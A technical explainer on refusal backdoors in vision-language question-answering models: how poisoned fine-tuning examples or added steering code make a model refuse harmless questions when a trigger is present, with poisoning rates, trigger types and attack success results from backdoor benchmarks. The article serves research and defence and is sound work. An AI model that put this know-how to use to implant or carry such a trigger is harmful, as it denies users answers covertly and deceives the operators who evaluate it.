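# Backdoor triggers that make visual question answering models refuse to answer

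## How a model answers questions about images, and what a backdoor is

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering natural-language questions about images. A backdoor in a VQA model is hidden behaviour that someone has placed in the model's weights or code and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives a target answer that the attacker chose in advance; otherwise it answers normally. In a refusal backdoor, the target answer is a refusal to a harmless question. For example, if someone asks how many slices of pizza are on the table and the photograph contains the trigger, the model writes "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that."

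Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its open-ended form. Crowd workers wrote about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 photographs and clip-art scenes, with instructions to stump an imaginary smart robot. Ten other workers then answered each question, in about nine cases out of ten with a single word. A model's answer earns a score by agreement with those ten people:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

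An answer gets full credit if it matches the answers of three workers, and a third of the credit if it matches only one. A refusal will almost always score zero, because the workers were told to answer with a brief, factual phrase.

### From a list of answers to written sentences

The evidence on backdoored VQA comes from two generations of model, and only the newer one can write a refusal of its own.

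*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known model of the older generation, which won that year's VQA Challenge. An object detector picks out regions of the image and describes each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. Using 36 regions works almost as well as using a larger, variable number. A small recurrent network turns the question into another vector. The model then averages the region vectors, weighted by their relevance to the question, and combines the result with the question vector. A classifier uses this combination to score 3,129 candidate answers, which are the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data.

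Such a model can only pick an entry from its list. In an example from *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021), the attacker's target answer is "wallet". An attacker could force an apology only if the list contained one, so results on these models concern fixed wrong answers and bear on refusals only by analogy. Developers also usually took the detector ready-made and left it unchanged while they trained the rest of the model. A trigger in the image therefore has to work through a component that was never trained to respond to it, which Walmer and colleagues found to be a serious obstacle for the attacker.

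Current vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and text and generate text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on these models, describes their usual three parts as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder typically cuts the image into small squares. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that each square (16 by 16 pixels, for example) becomes a vector, and a transformer then updates each vector using the others, so that it contains both local detail and some information about the whole scene.

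The projector converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. In the original LLaVA model, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector is a single trainable matrix W. It turns the image features Z into vectors H = WZ of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. In the newer Qwen3-VL, a two-layer network merges each 2-by-2 block of image features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the projected vectors in Qwen2.5-VL then go into the language model's context just like the embedding of any other token.

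The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let I be the image and x the text input, which consists of the question q and often a short instruction on how to answer. The probability of an answer y = (y₁, …, y_T) is a product over its tokens:

p(y | x, I) = p(y₁ | x, I) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, I) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x, I)

Under this formula, the model can answer with any token sequence, not just one from a list of permitted answers. "Two", "a red bicycle" and a polite refusal each have some probability for every image and question. The opening words have an unusually large influence on the answer because every later factor depends on them. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, I", most ordinary answers to a question about pizza have become improbable.

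### Fine-tuning

Developers seldom build a VLM from nothing. They take an existing one and adapt it by supervised fine-tuning on triples (I, x, y) of image, question and reference answer, changing the weights so as to reduce the average of

−log p(y | x, I)

The probability of the reference answer y is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and training raises the probability of each token in y given the tokens before it. The loss does not measure whether y is true or useful, so if y is a refusal, the model is trained to imitate it like any other answer.

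Developers also choose which weights to change. The standard runs in *BackdoorVLM* adjust the language model and the projector but not the vision encoder, which is common practice. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, uses fewer computing resources. It freezes all the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices in each layer. For the language model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this cuts the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

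Even light fine-tuning can implant a backdoor, and the backdoor doesn't have to be in any particular component of the VLM. In a *BackdoorVLM* run that used LoRA on the language model and projector, with the attacker controlling 5% of the training data, the model refused on 99.5% of inputs with the trigger and 0.2% of inputs without it. Full fine-tuning of the vision encoder alone gave similar results (99.8% and 0.0%).

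### The backdoor as a function

Write f(I, q) for the model's answer to question q about image I, and T for the operation that inserts the trigger. T may change some pixels, add a word to the question, or do both. A backdoored model then satisfies two conditions:

f(I, q) = the normal answer

f(T(I, q)) = the target answer

The equalities are idealised, because a VLM can phrase a normal answer in many ways and the target answer may be any one of a set. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, for instance, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) drew the target answer at random from several prepared refusals.

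The idea of a backdoor comes from work on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks that recognised handwritten digits or street signs normally unless a chosen mark appeared in the image. For example, a network classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it.

The first condition, normal behaviour on clean inputs, keeps the backdoor hidden. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the user tests the delivered model on private validation data and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold a*, so the attacker must meet that threshold on data he has never seen. Ordinary testing cannot expose the backdoor, because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger. Walmer and colleagues point out that a user may still discover the backdoor by accidentally submitting an input close enough to the trigger to activate it.

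The second condition is that the backdoor activates reliably when the trigger is present. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A model that refuses every question will always refuse triggered ones, but people would quickly stop using it. A model without a backdoor behaves normally but never activates. Meeting both conditions is harder because the same model must distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones with few errors in either direction.

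### Who the attacker may be

How hard that is depends on what the attacker can access. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A presentation by Vassilev lists capabilities that include control over the training set, the model or the source code, and the ability to query the model. For VQA models, this gives four possible attacker positions.

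Someone who supplies training data can slip altered triples into a dataset but can't control what happens afterwards. The developer then trains the model in good faith, with the ordinary loss, on partly false data.

An attacker who trains the model has far more freedom. In the outsourcing case that Gu and colleagues considered, the user sends a network design and a dataset to a contractor, who returns finished weights. The contractor can add data, change the training settings, set weights by hand, or replace the ordinary loss with one that treats clean and triggered examples separately and balances the two. An attacker doesn't even need the original training data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) demonstrates two attacks on VLMs that work without it.

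Someone who distributes a model can reach users who never hired him, who download it from a repository and perhaps fine-tune it further. *Phantasia* (2026) assumes a malicious provider of this kind. Fu and colleagues assume a less obvious one, who publishes a "teacher" model that other developers use to train their own. The attacker may also alter the program that runs the model and leave the learned weights unchanged, as in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026).

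An attacker who controls only the inputs cannot plant a backdoor, but he can activate an existing one if he knows the trigger. Otherwise, he can look for an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that alters an unmodified model's answer. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, formalise this as a search for a small change δ to the input with the model's parameters fixed.

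One person can hold several of these positions, and a working attack often requires it because planting a backdoor and setting it off are separate acts. A poisoned dataset does no harm until an image with the trigger reaches the deployed model. The attacker must therefore be able to submit images or use a trigger that other people will photograph and submit, like the sticker on the stop sign. The positions also determine what a defender can inspect. A company that bought a dataset can look through it, one that downloaded a finished model has only the weights and the code, and a customer of an online service sees only the answers.

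### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe most experiments with four numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target answer. The false-trigger rate (FTR) is the share of clean inputs, those without a trigger, that produce the same answer. Clean accuracy is the ordinary VQA score on clean inputs, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. Fu and colleagues test on 1,000 clean samples per dataset and a triggered copy of each. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

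| Measure | Count in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 970 refusals on 1,000 triggered pairs | 97.0% |
| FTR | 4 refusals on 1,000 clean pairs | 0.4% |
| Clean accuracy | VQA scores on the 1,000 clean pairs add up to 752 | 75.2% |
| Poisoning rate | 300 altered examples among 6,000 for training | 5.0% |

The four false refusals can have lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which is too little to notice in that figure, so the FTR has to be measured separately. A rate of 0.4% also matters in use, because a service that receives a million clean questions would refuse about 4,000 of them for no visible reason. Small test sets limit what one can conclude about rates this low. If none of 1,000 clean pairs draws a refusal, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence.

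*BackdoorVLM* trained a LLaVA-1.5 model with a poisoning rate of about 1%, using a faint pattern blended over the image as the trigger. The model's ASR for refusals was 97.3%, its FTR was 0.0%, and its clean accuracy was 75.1%, against 76.7% for the original model. The 1.6-point drop may not be due to the backdoor, because the original model had not gone through the extra fine-tuning. That fine-tuning also raised the captioning score from 106.1 to 126.2, so it clearly changed the model in ways unrelated to the trigger. Walmer and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring backdoored models against clean models trained in the same configuration.

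The FTR also needs a baseline, since a model without a backdoor may refuse some harmless questions. This hardly mattered in the *BackdoorVLM* tests, where neither unmodified model refused a measurable share of the clean questions. With a more cautious model, researchers would need to compare the FTR with the unmodified version's refusal rate before attributing refusals to a backdoor.

Studies use different names for these measures. *BackdoorVLM* calls the FTR, as defined here, the attack success rate without the trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) uses "FTR" for a narrower measure, the rate at which an incomplete or misplaced trigger activates a backdoor designed to require every part of the trigger in its proper place. That rate reached 100% in one text-only experiment, but it doesn't measure how the model treats clean inputs.

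Poisoning rates differ widely between studies. The main *BackdoorVLM* comparison uses about 1%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of defences, puts the trigger and a changed answer in 1,500 of 3,000 fine-tuning examples, or 50%. An attacker who supplies a small part of a large dataset could reach 1%, but 50% presupposes an attacker who runs the training. Fu and colleagues have separate rates for two training sets. They alter 5% of the images for the teacher model and vary the share of triggered images in the student's data.

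## What it means for the forced answer to be a refusal

A target answer is a refusal if it declines to answer the question and gives no substantive answer. Many sentences qualify, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that" and "I am unable to describe this picture", because they all leave the user without an answer. The question must be harmless and one the model can normally answer, because otherwise a refusal could be the right response.

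### Other answers an attacker could choose

*BackdoorVLM* sorts the targets of VLM backdoors into five categories: targeted refusal, malicious injection, jailbreak, concept substitution and perceptual hijack. The table shows invented outputs for four of these, plus a fixed wrong answer and gibberish, in response to the question "How many slices of pizza are on the table?" The correct answer is two.

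| Target | Output when the trigger is present | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that." | No answer |
| Fixed wrong answer | "Wallet." | A false answer |
| Concept substitution | "Two slices of banana." | A fluent answer with one concept swapped |
| Perceptual hijack | "This is a portrait of a woman, with no pizza." | An answer about some other image |
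| Malicious injection | "Two. Visit our shop today!" | The right answer plus the attacker's text |
| Gibberish | "Two of of table the" | Nothing usable |

The table has no row for a jailbreak backdoor because the question about pizza is harmless. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, so it removes a refusal, whereas a refusal backdoor adds one. The two effects are nearly opposite even in wording. In the *BackdoorVLM* tests, a jailbreak succeeded if the response began with "Sure, here is", while the refusals in the jailbreak data began with "I'm sorry, but".

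A forced refusal leaves the user without an answer, as gibberish would, but it is fluent and looks deliberate. An engineer who saw gibberish would probably investigate, because it looks like a malfunction.

### Refusals that have another cause

Models without a backdoor also refuse. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three VLMs on questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images, and sorted the refusals by the reason the model gave. In an evidence-based refusal, the model withholds an answer because the image doesn't show enough or the question rests on a false premise. In a safety refusal, it describes the request as harmful or disallowed. A generic refusal gives neither reason. Over-refusal is usually a safety refusal of a harmless question.

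An attacker can copy any of these refusals. If the target answer is "The image is too blurry to tell", the output reads as an evidence-based refusal, and only someone who looks at the image can see that it is false. Readers therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a backdoor caused the refusal. A backdoor caused it if the model would have answered the same question about the same image without the trigger.

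Some outputs are hard to classify even when the cause is known. If the model writes "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that. There are two slices," the user has the answer, so this is not a refusal under the definition above. Fu and colleagues also count a response as a refusal only if it provides no substantive caption or answer. Suresh and colleagues label such a response an attempted answer, but record separately that it mixes refusal language with an answer. The separate record is useful because they found that further training to make models refuse unanswerable questions can produce this mixture. It also matters if a program reads only the first sentence of the output.

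If the apology comes before a wrong number, the output is still an attempt to answer under Fu and colleagues' rule, which applies regardless of accuracy. The harm is closer to that of a fixed wrong answer than to that of a refusal.

"I can't see any pizza" is harder to classify without knowing the question. It is an answer to "Is there any pizza on the table?", and a false one if the pizza is there. In reply to "How many slices are there?", it could mean zero or that the model declines to count. An empty output also denies the user an answer, but it is better described as a denial of service that is not a refusal, because it doesn't decline anything. Fu and colleagues' wording would probably still include it, since it covers responses that fail to carry out the instruction.

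### Loss of availability

Security engineers distinguish attacks on integrity, which make a system's output wrong, from attacks on availability, which stop people from using the system. *BackdoorVLM* treats targeted refusal as a denial of service, which is a loss of availability. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* lists the same effect among integrity failures, since the model no longer produces the output it should. Both labels are defensible, but availability better describes the user's loss.

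A single refusal usually does less damage than a believable wrong answer. If an app refuses to read the dose on a medicine bottle, the user can ask another person, but a user who is given the wrong dose may take it. The damage grows when the attacker can choose which images the model refuses. A seller could put the trigger on photographs of his own goods so that an automated inspection never describes them. If the inspection software treats a missing answer as "no problem found", the goods would pass without being checked.

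A refusal is also harder to recognise as an attack than a wrong answer is. A user can check an answer such as "wallet" against the photograph and see that it is wrong. A generic refusal contains no claim about the photograph to check, and the user may well assume that the question fell under a safety rule.

A model may already refuse so many questions that a few more refusals go unnoticed. Without any special instruction, InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of the unanswerable questions that Suresh and colleagues gave it. Instructions can also raise refusal rates without any attack. A general instruction to refuse whatever should not be answered raised the rate for the smaller InternVL3-2B by up to 41.4 percentage points. Even an instruction about harmful requests raised that model's rate by up to 13.2 points, although every question was benign. An operator who sees refusals increase after a change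 to the system's instructions can therefore easily explain the increase without suspecting an attacker.

Text-only systems also refuse some questions without being attacked. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked question-answering systems that look up documents before replying. Before any attack, the systems refused 42.8% of the questions in one dataset and about 13% in each of two others, and the researchers had to discard those questions to measure the attack's effect. They then planted text in the document collection that activated the language model's safety guardrails. With GPT-4, this blocked 79.3% of the remaining questions in the first dataset. The attack changed no weights, so it is not a backdoor in the model, but the user sees the same kind of refusal.

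Refusals may still stand out in a log if the model uses the same sentence every time. Fu and colleagues' varied refusals would be less conspicuous in this respect.

### Three ways to count refusals

An attack success rate depends on what the researchers count as a refusal, and the main studies count differently.

*BackdoorVLM* scores attacks by exact match. An attack succeeds only if the model's output is identical to one fixed apology, which begins "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant". This rule is easy to apply, and anyone can reproduce the result. It almost never counts an ordinary answer as a success, but it misses every refusal that is worded differently. The 0.0% that *BackdoorVLM* reports for unmodified models therefore shows only that they did not write this particular apology on clean questions. They may still have declined some of those questions in other words.

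*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* counts an output as a refusal if it contains any of 16 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "I can't", "it is not safe" and "it is illegal". Exact match against a fixed string would not work because the attack makes the model word its own refusals. The list can still miss refusals, since it has no entry for "I am unable to", and it would also count a correct answer that contains a listed phrase as a refusal. The second error is a real risk in a dataset such as TextVQA, where many questions ask the model to read text in the image.

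Fu and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.7 Max, to decide whether each response was a refusal, giving it written definitions of a refusal and a non-refusal. They also labelled 200 responses from each of their four datasets by hand, and the judge's decisions matched 98.2% of these labels, all but about 14 of the 800. An error rate of 1.8% hardly affects an attack success rate near 100%, but it is larger than many of the false-trigger rates in the same study. Several of the false-trigger rates are exactly zero, so the judge evidently errs less often on ordinary clean answers, and its errors probably fall on borderline outputs. The judge also receives only the question and the response, not the image, so it can't check whether a statement such as "the picture is too dark" is true.

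The ten invented outputs below, all for images with the trigger, show how much the methods' results can differ. The attacker's fixed sentence is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that." The judge's column assumes that the judge applies Fu and colleagues' definitions correctly.

| Output | Number | Exact match | Phrase list | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that." | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
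| "Sorry, but I can't answer that." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "I am unable to discuss this picture." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that. There are two slices." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "It is illegal to park here." (asked what a sign means) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't see a dog, only two cats." (asked which animals are present) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Two." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ASR** | **10** | **40%** | **80%** | **60%** |

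The phrase list gives twice the ASR of exact match on the same outputs. Its errors also partly cancel, since it misses one real refusal and counts three outputs that are not refusals. Outputs in real experiments are usually less mixed. A model that has learned one fixed sentence almost perfectly will get nearly the same score from all three methods, but the scores differ more when the backdoor is weak or its wording varies. A gap of a few points between studies that use different scoring methods may therefore come from the scoring alone.

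Fu and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't need a finished response. They take the first token of each of several refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" and "Unable to answer", and add up the probabilities that the model gives these tokens at the start of its response. The sum can rise well before the model refuses anything. It measures only a tendency to refuse, however, since a response that opens with "Sorry" can still answer the question.

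### The refusal direction

Refusals that are worded differently may have the same cause inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector of several thousand numbers, called its activation. In 2024, interpretability researchers found that a single direction in the space of these activations largely controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

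They computed the direction as a difference of means. Take a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation for each at a chosen layer and token position, and average each set:

r = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests

Let u be r divided by its length, so that u has length 1. Two interventions on an activation x then test what the direction does:

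adding it: x′ = x + αu

removing it: x′ = x − (x · u)u

Here α sets how strongly x is pushed along the direction, and x · u measures how far x already extends along it. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (5, 2) and a harmless mean of (1, 2). Then r = (4, 0) and u = (1, 0). Adding 4u to the activation of a harmless question, say (1, 3), gives (5, 3). The first number now matches that of the harmful mean, and the second is unchanged. Removing the direction from (5, 1) gives (0, 1). In the real models, adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

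The same calculation works in VLMs, with an adjustment. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* computes a direction from a few dozen harmful and harmless text prompts, each paired with the same plain black image. Adding this direction to LLaVA-1.5's activations made the model refuse 98.7% of harmless questions about ordinary images. A direction computed without any image achieved only 64.8% at the same strength, so the text-only direction seems to be an imperfect match for the one a VLM uses when processing an image. At the greatest strength tested, the refusal rate on the same questions fell to 12.9%, and the researchers warn that excessive steering destabilises the model's output.

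Suresh and colleagues built a direction without any harmful requests. They took visual questions that a model naturally refused and ones it naturally answered, matched the two sets by type of question, and subtracted the mean activation for the answered set from the mean for the refused set. Adding this direction modestly increased refusals of unanswerable questions, and the researchers saw no sign of blanket refusal on requests to describe an image. The effect may be smaller because the direction is different or because it was added at lower strength. The researchers also caution that an intervention can show that a direction influences refusal without showing that the unmodified model relies on it alone.

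Later work on language models suggests that "a single direction" is too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different categories of request and breaks them down into smaller components. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) cites evidence that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It also examines cases where a model refused a statement but did not refuse the same content put as a question and then affirmed. Restoring the internal difference between the two versions brought the refusal back in 12 of 13 selected cases. If harmfulness and refusal are separable, a trigger might cause a refusal without causing the model to represent the question as harmful.

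### Does a refusal backdoor reuse this machinery?

Most chat models can already refuse, and shifting their activations along a single direction can cause them to do so. A refusal backdoor might therefore only need to connect its trigger to that direction, whereas a backdoor with the target "wallet" has no similar existing mechanism to use. If this is right, refusal should be unusually easy to implant.

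The architectural backdoor provides the most direct support. Its added code pushes the activations along the refusal direction when a trigger word appears, without any training of the model's weights. Connecting a trigger to the model's existing refusal mechanism is therefore enough to create a refusal backdoor. But the attackers built that connection by hand, so their success does not show that a model trained on poisoned examples would learn the same one. Such a model could instead memorise the target sentence as an arbitrary string of tokens.

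The *BackdoorVLM* results suggest that models can memorise an arbitrary phrase without much difficulty. With a one-word text trigger, LLaVA-1.5 learned to append such a phrase to its answers as reliably as it learned to refuse, at 100.0% in both cases. In Qwen2.5-VL, a faint image trigger worked better for refusals (64.3%) than for the appended phrase (29.9%). This gap could support the reuse argument, but it could also arise because appending a phrase is harder, since the model must complete its normal answer before it produces the attacker's text.

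Evidence about the internal workings of backdoored models comes from text-only models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppressing one feature in Qwen3-8B eliminated a refusal backdoor. They also computed a difference-of-means direction from triggered and clean prompts for a different backdoor, and applying it to the refusal backdoor reduced that backdoor's success by 77%.

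This feature is unlikely to be a simple refusal switch, because it also mattered for other backdoors. Suppressing it cut a jailbreak backdoor by 89% and a backdoor that printed a threatening message by 97%. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified it on clean prompts, the model refused only 39% of them. They think their shared features may switch the model between modes of behaviour, but say the precise role of these features is still unclear. They also suggest, as a likely explanation rather than a finding, that refusal backdoors resist suppression during training because they overlap with ordinary safety mechanisms.

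Reuse is therefore a plausible conjecture for VLMs backdoored through poisoned training. A direct test would compute the refusal direction on the clean model and remove it from the backdoored one. If the refusal backdoor stopped working while a backdoor with a fixed wrong answer kept working, reuse would be the better explanation. Removing the direction to repair a backdoored model would also weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

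## Implanting the backdoor with poisoned training examples

An attacker can create a refusal backdoor by altering only the training data. Suppose one of the training triples (I, x, y) contains a photograph of a bird, the question "What colour is the bird's belly?" and the answer "Brown." The attacker inserts the trigger into the image or the question and replaces the answer with a refusal. He does the same to some other triples, mixes them with a much larger number of clean ones and passes the mixture on to the developer, who fine-tunes a model on it as usual.

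Refusals take less preparation than most target answers. In *BackdoorVLM*, every poisoned triple has the same apology as its answer, so the attacker doesn't need to know the right one. The attacker also doesn't need to write counterexamples, because the clean triples already teach the model to answer when the trigger is absent.

The clean part of the training set in *BackdoorVLM* consists of about 20,000 triples, drawn from image captions, VQA pairs and dialogues about images. The researchers added either 200 or 1,000 poisoned triples:

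200 / 20,200 ≈ 1.0%

1,000 / 21,000 ≈ 4.8%

They call these poisoning rates 1% and 5%.

### The loss over clean and poisoned data

Let there be N clean triples and M poisoned ones, and write (I′, x′, y*) for a poisoned triple, where y* is the refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning then minimises

L = [ Σ over clean triples of −log p(y | x, I) + Σ over poisoned triples of −log p(y* | x′, I′) ] / (N + M)

The developer sees only one sum over N + M examples. Splitting it in two shows how much influence the attacker has, because minimising L is the same as minimising

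average clean loss + (M/N) · average poisoned loss

The poisoned average has a weight of 0.01 with 200 poisoned triples and 0.05 with 1,000. *BackdoorVLM* replaces M/N with a free weight λ, which it sets to 1 for data poisoning. Its formula averages the clean and poisoned terms separately, so λ = 1 would give 200 poisoned triples as much influence as 20,000 clean ones. Setting λ = 1 matches ordinary fine-tuning only if the two terms are sums instead. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ, but one who only supplies data can change only M, the number of poisoned triples.

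The loss is low on both the clean and the poisoned triples only if the model has learned the backdoor, meaning it refuses to answer when the trigger is present and answers otherwise.

Now suppose the model can't detect the trigger. It must then give the refusal the same probability r on every input, and the part of the loss that depends on r is

−M log r − N log(1 − r)

This is smallest at r = M/(N + M), the poisoning rate. With 200 poisoned triples, the model would give the refusal a probability of about 1% on every input. If it outputs its most probable answer, it will never refuse. A failed attack at a low poisoning rate should therefore produce an ASR near 0% and leave no visible sign that the data were poisoned.

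### Why the model learns the shortcut

Refusing is easy for a model that can detect the trigger, because it doesn't have to find the bird, find its belly or name the colour, as it would to answer a real question. It mainly has to learn to link the trigger to the first words of the apology, since each later word follows from the ones before it.

Poisoned examples also reinforce one another during training. The gradient of an example's loss determines how training changes the weights. According to *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, the updates from poisoned examples are probably more concentrated in one direction because these examples all share one target, while clean examples have many. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) expresses the effect of a constant trigger as an approximation. If a batch contains n poisoned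 examples and g is the gradient due to the trigger, then

sum of the n poisoned gradients ≈ n · g

In an idealised case, 200 poisoned examples each produce a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, so their sum has length 200. If 20,000 clean examples produce gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions, those gradients largely cancel, and their sum typically has a length of about √20,000 ≈ 141. Real clean gradients are not unrelated, so the comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, but it shows how 1% of the data can have a lasting effect.

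In experiments, image classifiers also usually learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the training loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, and faster still at higher poisoning rates. *BackdoorBench* found the same pattern in most cases. The exception was the small patch from Gu and colleagues' original attack, for which the poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly than the clean loss, although the backdoor eventually worked well. VLMs are also slow to learn backdoors triggered by small patches.

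The model stays accurate on clean images because learning to refuse when the trigger is present barely conflicts with learning to answer when it is absent. Clean images almost never contain the trigger, so a response that depends on it rarely affects them. If an update makes the model more likely to refuse in general, the loss on the many clean triples rises and later updates reverse the change.

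### Results at a poisoning rate of 1%

*BackdoorVLM* covers twelve attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Three attacks put the trigger in the text, five in the image, and four in both. The researchers combined these attacks with the five categories of target answer wherever the combination made sense. To test whether a backdoor activated, they had GPT-4o write varied questions about images from a validation set. They kept the vision encoder frozen in the main experiments.

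The table gives the refusal results for triggers in the text or the image alone. The fifth image attack is missing because it works only for concept substitution.

| Trigger | ASR, LLaVA | ASR, Qwen | VQA score, LLaVA | VQA score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 76.7 | 83.1 |
| One word | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.2 | 81.7 |
| Several words | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.2 | 81.7 |
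| A sentence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.2 | 81.7 |
| Small image patch | 0.0% | 5.2% | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| Sinusoidal signal over the image | 0.0% | 14.0% | 75.2 | 81.8 |
| Picture blended over the image | 97.3% | 64.3% | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Whole image replaced | 99.9% | 94.9% | 75.1 | 81.8 |

The FTR was 0.0% in every case. The VQA scores fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points, but they fell by almost the same amount when the backdoor failed. LLaVA lost 1.4 points with the small patch, which never made it refuse. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the extra fine-tuning, and the backdoor lowers LLaVA's score by a few tenths of a point at most.

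The near-perfect results for text triggers fit the explanation in *BackdoorVLM* that VLMs are more sensitive to instructions than to visual features. The frozen vision encoder probably contributes too, because an image trigger can work only if it already changes the encoder's output, while a trigger word reaches the trained language model directly.

The image triggers are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that a change over a large area is easier to learn than a small patch. The patch also appeared at a different place in each image, so the model had to learn to recognise it anywhere. But the sinusoidal signal, a regular wave pattern, covers the whole image and still failed completely on LLaVA, which the researchers attribute to the model's robustness to such triggers. Area is evidently not the only factor. The model matters too, since the blended picture worked much better on LLaVA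 than on Qwen.

The results for the whole-image trigger are less significant than they seem, because this attack replaces the user's photograph with one fixed picture and the model only has to recognise that picture. The attack also can't make the model refuse questions about a particular photograph, such as a seller's picture of his goods, because it removes that photograph. Among the image triggers that leave the photograph recognisable, only the blended picture worked reliably at 1%, and only on LLaVA.

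### Why the same patch works at 5%

With 1,000 poisoned triples, the small patch made LLaVA refuse on 99.3% of triggered inputs, up from 0.0% with 200. The refusal rate for the sinusoidal signal rose from 0.0% to 98.8%. The attacks are the same, so the extra poisoned data must have made the difference. It raises the weight of the poisoned loss from 0.01 to 0.05 and the average number of poisoned examples in a batch of 128 from 1.3 to 6.1, so nearly every update contains a weak but consistent training signal.

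The model may need to see the patch a certain number of times, whatever percentage of the data is poisoned. Longer training at a 1% poisoning rate provides some evidence for this. In *BackdoorVLM*, the patch's success rate rose quickly over the first few epochs (complete passes through the training data). Each epoch repeats the same 200 poisoned triples, which increases the number of updates that involve the trigger without changing the poisoning rate. Training for too long made the model overfit the poisoned examples and worsened its normal answers.

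*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for text-only models. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. If this also holds for VLMs, 1,000 poisoned triples could be as dangerous in a set of a million as in a set of 21,000, although the poisoning rate would be only 0.1%. *BackdoorVLM* can't settle this because its clean set stayed the same size, so the number and percentage of poisoned triples rose together.

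The amount of poisoned data required also depends on the trigger. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM. The task was image captioning, and the target was "banana", not a refusal. At 10%, all six image triggers had success rates above 76%. At 0.5%, a six-character text trigger worked on only 4.8% of inputs, while a twelve-character version worked on 54.4%. Text triggers therefore don't work at every poisoning rate, and 200 examples may have been enough in *BackdoorVLM* because its text triggers were easy to learn.

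This is also a reason to be cautious about high attack success rates in studies of defences, which need working backdoors to test against. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) raised the poisoning rate wherever an attack was too weak. All six of its attacks used a fixed phrase that was not a refusal, so their success rates are weak evidence of how a refusal trigger would perform at a 1% poisoning rate.

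### Which part of the model the attacker trains

*BackdoorVLM* also used the patch at 5% to compare the effect of training different components of LLaVA. Each was trained on the same kind of poisoned data, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The VQA scores in the table are from the refusal runs.

| Trained weights | Refusal ASR | Refusal FTR | VQA score | Concept substitution ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
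| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 0.0% | 75.8 | 41.4% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 0.0% | 75.1 | 64.0% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 0.1% | 75.2 | 64.8% |
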